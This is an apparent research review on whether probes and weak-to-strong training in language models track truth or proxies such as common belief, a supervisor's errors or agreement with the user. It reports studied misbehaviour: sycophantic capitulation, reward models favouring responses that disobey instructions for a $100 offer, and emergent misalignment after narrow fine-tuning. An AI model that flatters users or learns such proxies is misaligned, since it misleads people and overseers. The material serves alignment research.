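An ordinary probe is trained on sentences that people have labeled, so it may learn what those people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers each yes/no question in a set both ways. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.

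The researchers run both versions through the model and record the activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. Write p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. The loss for each pair is

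loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make this term zero. The second term measures confidence and rules out that probe, because the term is small only if one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers scored each test set both ways and kept the better result.

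Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would have this logical structure. A probe that satisfied it could reveal what a model had represented as true even when the model's output was false. They tested six models on ten datasets of film and product reviews, topics, story endings and other questions. CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets). Reading the answer from the model's output, after balancing the two possible answers, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with correct labels gave 83.7 per cent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between those two methods.

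Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions gave better evidence. They lowered the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. However, the model behaved similarly when the opening questions were answered correctly, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the wrong answers.

CCS often did well with few contrast pairs. A simpler method, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1 per cent accuracy. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature. But people agree on the answers to most of the questions they used, such as whether a review is favourable, so a feature representing what most people would say could have done about as well.

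### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the structure CCS relies on is not unique to truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that sorts questions by whether they mention an animal therefore has the lowest possible loss. They also proved a second theorem, that any probe can be turned into one that has the same loss, under a slightly corrected formula, and sorts the questions in any chosen way.

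A linear probe may be unable to express most of these solutions, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50 per cent). Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Whether a probe did this depended on its random starting weights.

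In a more realistic version, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose this opinion at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual tone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, so this result doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

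Another experiment left out the stated opinion. The prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts by topic but misclassified the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the right answer was still in the activations, but it was less prominent than the distraction. A forecaster who ranks features by prominence could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who counts the labels needed to train a probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most salient difference within a pair, which is between "Yes" and "No", on the assumption that the next most salient difference is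 knowledge.

Of these tests, the one most relevant to the problem of common belief used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With a plain prompt, the unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla, and true and false answers did not form visible clusters in its activations. The methods did better when the prompt asked for literal answers and warned against common myths. Truth may therefore be less prominent where people are often wrong, and its prominence depends on the wording of the prompt. A forecaster would have to choose a prompt and would have no principled way to do so.

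Researchers also disagree about how many truth-like features a model has. Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, has suggested that there may be few enough for researchers to find them all and then identify which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If they are right, a human simulator could use features the model already learned in pretraining.

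### Models that know better than they answer

*Quirky* models offer a cleaner test of whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and to classify a city as being in the Northern Hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich.

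In the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to detect either. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false example above every true one.

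On hard questions, a probe fitted to Bob's answers in his own prompts scored 0.53 against the truth, and one fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe, logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those in its training set. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap on hard questions when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the examples, which is its intended use.

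The results depended on the layer. Early layers carried little information about the answer. In Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output instead. The researchers recommend probing the earliest layer where the improvement over chance on familiar data is at least 95 per cent of the best available. A comparison between truth and a proxy could also depend on the layer.

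These models show that truth can remain readable after fine-tuning has taught a model to output something else. They don't show that truth is represented separately from popular errors, because almost nobody believes Bob's rules and the models learned to follow them in fine-tuning.

### One truth direction or several

If a probe has found truth in general, it should also work on subjects and sentence types that it has not seen. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, checked this on four Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. They took true and false statements about which countries cities are in from earlier work, and added new ones about how many cities on a list are in a given country and about arithmetic. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

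| Probe trained on | Tested on | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" and similar | The same kind of statement with "not" | 4–10 | about 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 25 | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 25 | 0.57 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | 25 | below 0.65 |

If the early layers recorded only whether a city and a country go together, a probe on those layers would be right about plain statements and wrong about every negated one, which would explain the score near zero. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both. The failure on counting has a different explanation. A probe trained directly on lists of five cities scored 0.82, so the information was present, but training on the easier task had not produced a probe that could detect it.

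Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a truth direction nearly unrelated to the one found without the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly finds that representations of truthfulness degrade under superficial changes of wording in several model families, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that irrelevant context shifts a sentence's position along truth directions.

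The results for larger models are more encouraging. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and also worked well on the other four. They propose that some directions in a model work across many subjects and others work only within one.

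Two papers seem to contradict this, though both study whether a model's answer is correct, which differs slightly from whether a sentence it reads is true. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks point in roughly unrelated directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions fitted to school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, no pair scored above 0.31. Measuring how readable truth is on science questions could therefore tell a forecaster little about how readable it is on popular myths.

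However, this measure of similarity can mislead. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary explained 98 per cent. The stronger evidence in *The Geometries of Truth* is that probes trained on a varied set of tasks were substantially less accurate on a task left out of training. Ying and colleagues found a probe that worked on all their datasets, but they trained it on examples from each one. A general truth direction may therefore exist but be hard to find without reliable labels in the area of interest.

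### What other people believe

Psychologists test whether children understand other minds with false-belief stories. A character puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, and then someone moves the toy, so the reader knows where it is but the character doesn't. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) uses such stories with two models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes could decode both the character's belief and the view of an all-knowing observer, and the representations favoured the observer's view. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also reports that many parts of the video model LLaVA-Next-Video encode a character's belief linearly.

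A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), adds that pushing activations along these probes' directions changed how models did on such stories, so the representations affect behaviour. It also reports that the all-knowing view is fairly stable, while representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that belief and reality share one place, and that the model retrieves one or the other into it depending on the question.

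In these stories, the model's representation of reality seems more robust than its representation of what a character believes. That may not hold for popular myths, because the model may have seen a myth thousands of times in pretraining, whereas it reads about a character's belief only a few lines earlier.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the closest test of long-held false beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They fitted a truth probe to Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to once-accepted claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They also fine-tuned copies of the model to answer as 15 historical figures and types, including Darwin, and scored each copy with a new probe. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the discarded beliefs scored 0.43 after this training, while claims accepted then and true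 today scored 0.86. The training had raised the discarded beliefs' score by only 0.05, from about 0.38.

The probe therefore places old errors well below truths but above ordinary falsehoods. This may be because people once believed them, but old errors may also be more plausible or appear more often in print. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear. They also found that when the model took on a historical role, through a prompt or fine-tuning, scores fell less for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A truth probe is thus at least slightly sensitive to whose beliefs the model is expressing.

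### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user is a different kind of proxy, because the user's opinion is often in the prompt. Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked each question again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely distinguished the cases where the model abandoned its answer to agree from those where it kept it, scoring only about 0.55.

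The separation was weaker before the model was trained as an assistant. Probes trained on other truths scored 0.74 on this test in the pretrained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The relation between truth and agreement can therefore change during the training whose outcome a forecaster wants to predict.

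Several studies examine how models represent agreement with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares agreeing with a user who is right to agreeing with one who is wrong. In early layers, the model's representations separated agreement from disagreement but did not distinguish these two cases. By layer 25, the directions for the two cases were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.07. Praise for the user had a separate direction throughout the network.

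Researchers have had mixed success using such directions to change behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that adjusting a subset of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, works better than adjusting other parts of the model for controlling whether it drops a correct answer when a user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction for giving in. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), sycophantic and factual agreement lie in distinct places, but the steering direction overlaps almost equally with both, so using it to reduce flattery would probably reduce justified agreement too.

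### From decoding to use

We don't yet know whether truth is easier to decode than common belief. The results from the false-belief stories suggest that it is. However, the Alice experiments show that an opinion can be more prominent than the truth, and the TruthfulQA experiments show that truth can be hard to find where misconceptions are common. None of these results compares the number of labels, or the description length, that a probe needs for each property.

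Sturgeon and colleagues have written statements that would suit this comparison. They include true and false claims, with accepted and rejected examples of each. A researcher could train one probe to sort the statements by truth and another to sort them by whether people of the time believed them, then compare how quickly the probes learn. Studying present-day beliefs would require a survey of what people think. The result would apply only to the chosen model, layer and prompt.

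Even a clear result would not show that fine-tuning follows the easier feature. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the direction that identified truth in every domain, its preference for correct answers became slightly weaker, while pushing along directions specific to one domain strengthened it. The direction that identifies truth most broadly may therefore play little part in producing the model's answers.

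In the role-playing experiments, training on 300 answers in character was enough to make Llama speak as a historical figure, but its truth probe scores moved very little. A model can thus learn to assert false things by changing how it speaks, with little change in what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. This fine-tuning moved some false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale and substantially rotated the truth direction. To find out which feature a model learns to use from feedback, researchers have to fine-tune it on labels that contain mistakes and test it where those labels differ from the truth.

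## What do weak-to-strong experiments show about salience?

To see how a model responds to mistaken labels, researchers need a supervisor whose mistakes they can identify. Human raters are a poor choice because the researchers may get the same questions wrong. In the study that founded this line of research, published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the rater and trained a much larger one on its labels. When the large model becomes more accurate than its supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

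### A small model labels, a large model learns

The researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is right. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels new examples and gets some wrong. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's accuracy, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of what the large model could do with a perfect supervisor.

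The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

Suppose the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, the student 79 per cent, and the ceiling is 85 per cent. The student has closed 9 of the 15 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 60 per cent. If the student copied its supervisor exactly, PGR would be zero.

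A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. In a side experiment, an old image classifier called AlexNet supervised two newer vision models that had never seen labels in pretraining:

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher.

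This design makes the intended concept harder to learn than the grammar experiments did, because the labels follow the supervisor instead of always following the target. In the invented example, a student that imitated the supervisor would match every label, while one that always gave the correct answer would match only 70 per cent of them. The training labels therefore favour imitation, and a positive PGR means that something else led the student toward the correct answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already represents the task well after pretraining, so the labels only need to bring out an ability it already has.

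### Good results on language tasks, poor ones on reward models

The study used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. It covered 22 language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment; chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move; and the human comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | With a larger student |
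|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% in some cases where the two models were closer in size | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

The task closest to human feedback had the worst results. Burns and colleagues don't know why and list the difference among their open questions.

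The reward-modelling result also has to be read differently from the others, because the "correct" labels in that task are human raters' choices. The ceiling is a large model trained to predict those choices. A student with a PGR of 100 per cent would predict them as well as the large model does, including any preference for longer answers or answers that agree with the rater. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can recover human judgments from a small model's imitation of them. It can't show whether a model recovers the truth from human judgments.

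### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained to fit the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would make PGR zero. In practice, the data are limited and training is short, but the students still moved toward imitation. On the reward-modelling task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the dataset. Since no example had been repeated, memorizing individual examples could not explain the drop, so the student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors.

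Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking the student against correct labels. The length of training also affects which rule the model ends up following, so it matters to a forecast.

Another sign of imitation is how often the student and supervisor agree. If the supervisor is right on 70 per cent of test examples and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 80 per cent, they must share a mistake on at least 10 per cent. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three settings.

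However, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers infer that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This would help explain the high PGR on language tasks. In an appendix, they examine what happens when the mistakes are easier to learn.

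The first test used linear probes on a model's representations of science questions. Each supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the numbers in the representation, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it ended up little more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then made a new set of equally accurate labels by randomly flipping correct answers. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random errors to a probe supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

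In a second test, on the language datasets, the researchers kept the number of errors fixed and changed which examples had them. They flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the examples about which a well-trained large model was least certain or most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these versions. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors, but they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. A rater's error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn from her.

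The most extreme test added the supervisor's answer to each prompt as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", followed by "What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating the stated opinion, which made the proxy about as easy to extract as it could be. Average PGR fell to 0.2 per cent, from about 20 per cent on the original tasks. Feedback data in which users state an opinion and raters reward agreement would have much the same structure.

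Burns and colleagues ran this test because they expect imitation to be harder to avoid with human supervisors, whom future models may predict very well. Imitation of a small supervisor model fell as models got larger, but imitation of a human supervisor could rise, since larger models are generally better at predicting what people write.

### Tests of salience

The researchers expected students to do better when the desired concept is salient to them. To raise its salience before training on reward modelling, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the comparison data, without showing it which answer the raters had preferred. This generative fine-tuning improved PGR by about 10 to 20 per cent (apparently percentage points), even when measured against the higher ceiling that the same step produced. Combined with stopping training at the best moment,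 it brought PGR to about 30 to 40 per cent.

This resembles Lovering and colleagues' proposal to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning. But Burns and colleagues do not report how salient the raters' preferences were before and after the extra step. The step may have helped in some other way, such as by making the model more familiar with this kind of conversation. Some of the answers also came from people or stronger models, so their text could have contained information that a weak supervisor would lack.

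For the language tasks, the researchers did propose a measure. If a concept is salient, they reasoned, a linear probe on the model's activations should be able to read it. They compared several combinations of probing and fine-tuning, averaged over a subset of the datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
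| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The middle figure is surprising because training on mistaken labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, closing 60 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of the model fine-tuned on weak labels, so, as with the quirky models, the activations contained better information than the model's output.

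The result makes forecasting harder, because a probe applied before training would have scored 72 per cent and missed part of what the model could learn. Salience also changed during training, so a forecaster can't rely on a single measurement of it. However, the probes used only the final layer, and other research has found truth easier to read from middle layers.

To support forecasting, an experiment would have to show that tasks with higher salience before training tend to have higher PGR afterwards. Averages over tasks can't show this. Suppose a probe scores 80 per cent on task A and 64 per cent on task B, and one task has a PGR of 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent. The averages are 72 and 50 per cent whichever task has the higher PGR, but the probe would have been a useful guide only if that task was A. Burns and colleagues don't report this correlation, but they plot probe accuracy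 and fine-tuning results for individual datasets, so a researcher could make the comparison for the tasks that have both.

Even a strong correlation would hold only for one way of training. The study shows this with a change to the loss function, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student's target is the supervisor's label. With the new loss, it becomes

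target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30 per cent chance of being true and the student's own answer rounds to "true", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student therefore learns to disagree with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Both results came from the same pretrained model and weak labels, so no measurement of salience before training could have predicted both without taking the loss into account.

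### Salient compared with what?

Burns and colleagues ask what makes a concept easy to elicit and how to define "salience" well. In their experiments, they treat salience as linear readability in one place and as the model's familiarity with the data in another. They also suggest that eliciting a salient concept should require little change to the model.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches, without any correct answers, for labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to a language model. The researchers made a dataset of paired poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, and they concluded that the concept was not salient. Yet the presence of the word "sun" must be very easy for a classifier to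 learn from a few labelled examples. A feature can therefore be extractable, meaning easy to learn from labels, without being salient, because salience in this sense depends on the feature's connection to the task description.

Human feedback supplies both labels and a task description, and both could affect what a model learns. Asking the model to judge whether answers are true could lead it to use truth from the start, even if common belief is easier to extract. The description may help less if a more prominent concept competes with it.

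Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make eliciting truth look too easy, because many contain no feature more salient than truth. They tested methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task. One dataset consisted of political statements, each labeled for accuracy and, separately, for political leaning, which was unrelated to accuracy. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge accuracy. In a set of online comments, the methods similarly tended to find toxicity instead of other properties. None of the methods performed reliably well.

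These experiments suggest a reason for caution about the 22 language datasets, although they are not weak-to-strong experiments. A student might recover the right answer to a science question because the question suggests no competing answer. It could do worse on political claims or popular myths. The confidence loss might even hurt there, since it strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, which may come from common belief.

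The word "salient" can also make such results seem better explained than they are. If researchers call political leaning more salient only because the methods found it, they have described the outcome without predicting it.

### Which errors a student inherits

Later theory replaces the general idea of salience with a narrower question: which of the supervisor's mistakes can the student's representations express? Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, answer it for models that learn a linear function on top of fixed representations. Let y be the list of correct labels for n examples. Let P_w be an operation that keeps the part of such a list that the weak model can express with its main features, and let P_s do the same for the strong model. Under their assumptions,

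prediction gap ≈ (1/n) × ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖².

The gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of a copy trained on correct labels. Reading the formula from right to left, we see that I − P_w removes what the weak supervisor can learn, which leaves its errors. P_s then keeps the errors that the strong model can also express with its main features. The student inherits these errors and filters out the rest.

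In one example, the correct label is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor sees this number mixed with noise, and the signal makes up 60 per cent of the mixture's variance. The supervisor's average squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from predictions that are too close to the average and 0.24 comes from the noise. The student represents the correct number clearly but has no useful feature for the noise. It reproduces the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training set. On new examples, its predictions are still too close to the average but no longer contain the noise, so its error is 0.16. A model can therefore fit mistaken labels closely in training without repeating all of the mistakes on new examples.

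Xue and colleagues then removed y from the formula. The size of P_s(I − P_w), which they measure by the most it can stretch any list of labels, puts an upper bound on the gap and requires no correct labels for the student's task. They tested how well it tracks the student's error:

| Task | Student | Supervisors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear model on fixed representations |
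| Two ethics datasets | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | Linear classifier on fixed representations |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The rank correlations were strong in all three settings. The measure also worked among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, where the number of dimensions in a model's activations was a poor guide to the student's error. This is evidence that representations measured in advance can predict something about training on mistaken labels. The last test also fine-tuned whole language models, a case the theory doesn't cover.

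But each test varied the supervisor and kept the student and the task the same. The measure ranked supervisors. It doesn't predict whether a given student would do better on science questions than on popular myths, which is the kind of prediction a forecaster of truthfulness needs. Because it leaves out the labels, it also gives the same number for the same sentences whether the intended concept is truth or common belief.

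The choice of representation mattered too. For the language models, Xue and colleagues used activations from across the network after finding that the last layer gave worse results. A forecaster would have to make such choices before seeing the outcome.

Other theory papers describe related ways a student can improve on its teacher. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) show that a student can learn easy features of the task from the teacher and use its own pretraining to learn harder ones that the teacher can't capture. They also prove that a student can correct for a teacher trained with too little regularization, the penalty that discourages overfitting. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that pretraining has already sorted the strong model's neurons into groups by task, which presupposes the salience that a forecaster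 would have to measure.

### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that no label-free measure can work in general. One of their examples has three features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. A supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths, one of which is the negative of the other:

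| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |

The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are identical in the two cases, but training the student worsens results in one and improves them in the other. A researcher cannot work out which case she is in from unlabelled data, however much she has.

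This doesn't contradict the correlations that Xue and colleagues found. Their supervisors were models trained on correct labels, so the supervisors' errors reflected what their representations could not express. Li and Cai show that knowing how the supervisors were trained can supply part of the missing information. But nobody trained human raters on correct answers by a known rule, and researchers can't inspect the raters' representations to calculate P_w.

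Another approach is to measure how far the student departs from its supervisor. According to a 2024 result by Charikar and colleagues, which Li and Cai restate, the gain equals the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels if the student can express the correct answer exactly. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends this theory to other measures of error. The rule fails in the example above because the truth includes a feature that the student lacks. The difference is 1 in both cases, but the gains are −1 and 3. A forecaster could rely on the rule only if she already knew that the model fully represents the truth on the questions that matter.

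A supervisor's accuracy does not reliably predict its value to the student. In one simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors pointed equally in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. In the OpenAI tests, too, labels of equal accuracy produced very different students.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to decide whether training a student will help. Li and Cai simulated this decision, allowing a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake. About 100 to 110 correct labels were enough when all the decisions depended on the same missing information. When the decisions were independent, the number rose from 175 for two decisions to 749 for 256. These figures depend on the noise and margins chosen for the simulation, and the theory covers only linear students and squared error.

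For truthfulness, a forecaster could compare the raters' labels with correct ones and train a classifier on the pretrained model's activations to predict where the raters go wrong. If a few hundred examples are enough for the classifier to predict errors on new claims, the model can represent those errors and will probably learn many of them from the feedback. This would directly measure how easily the raters' mistakes can be extracted from the model, using human errors instead of a small model's.

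## What have models been found to learn from feedback data?

Researchers can score a forecast only against what a model does after training. The weak-to-strong experiments found a low PGR on reward modelling, but that figure doesn't show which rule the student learned. Other researchers have come closer to finding this out, either by training models on ordinary feedback and testing them where the intended concept and a proxy disagree, or by searching a dataset for the features it rewards. Most of them weren't trying to forecast, so we also have to ask whether a measurement taken before training would have predicted their results.

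### From Python problems to American history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of question and tested them on another. The models, versions of Meta's language model LLaMA with up to 30 billion parameters, had to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction. The researchers assembled 69 pairs of training and test sets, which they call distribution shifts.

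Some of these are "extreme" shifts, in which the test questions differ from the training questions in subject, difficulty, language or format but aren't designed to expose a particular mistake. The "probing" shifts consist largely of separating examples aimed at one proxy. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in testing. In another, the test prompts offer the responder $100 to disobey the instruction.

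The largest model did well on many of the extreme shifts. After training on Python programming problems, it chose the better response to 84 per cent of questions about US history, where guessing would give 50 per cent. That was 87 per cent of the accuracy it could reach when trained on the history questions. On programming problems in an altered version of Python, it reached 96 per cent of its best accuracy.

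On the probing shifts, a reward model trained on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for them. Reward models also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured responses that repeated human misconceptions or typical human reasoning errors. Models that did well on the extreme shifts failed in the same ways. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned features that usually accompany good responses, without learning to judge whether a response follows its instruction.

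The intended concept in this study is instruction-following, which sometimes conflicts with truth. A model that always preferred the truth would fail when instructed to give an inaccurate answer, but it would not fall for misconceptions. So neither truth nor instruction-following explains the whole pattern.

A pilot with a smaller model would have predicted much of the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy across the 69 shifts. The larger model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.90 with that of the 7-billion one, and 0.74 with that of a separate 3-billion one. These sizes span only a factor of ten, so the result may not hold over larger gaps. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

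### The pull of typical text

A much simpler measurement also predicted some of the outcomes. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p over the words).

Suppose a model assigns the two words of an answer probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The words take 1 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if each word were chosen from four equally likely ones. Text with low perplexity usually resembles the model's pretraining data.

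Clymer and colleagues picked whichever response had the lower perplexity under the pretrained model. This rule's accuracy on a test set correlated at 0.7 with the fine-tuned reward model's accuracy, which accounts for about half of the variation between shifts. The rule and the reward model made the same choice on 70 per cent of test examples, while the reward model chose correctly on 66 per cent on average. A forecaster would have done slightly better by predicting that the reward model would choose the more likely text than by predicting that it would be right. She could have made these predictions before fine-tuning and without labels for the test questions.

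The match is surprising because a reward model doesn't start out with a preference for likely text. Its final layer has random weights, and if the researchers swapped the labels "good" and "bad", the model would learn the opposite preference. The match doesn't seem to come from both methods failing on questions that are too hard for the model. When trained on the test topic, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on most of the shifts, and this accuracy had almost no correlation with how well it generalized.

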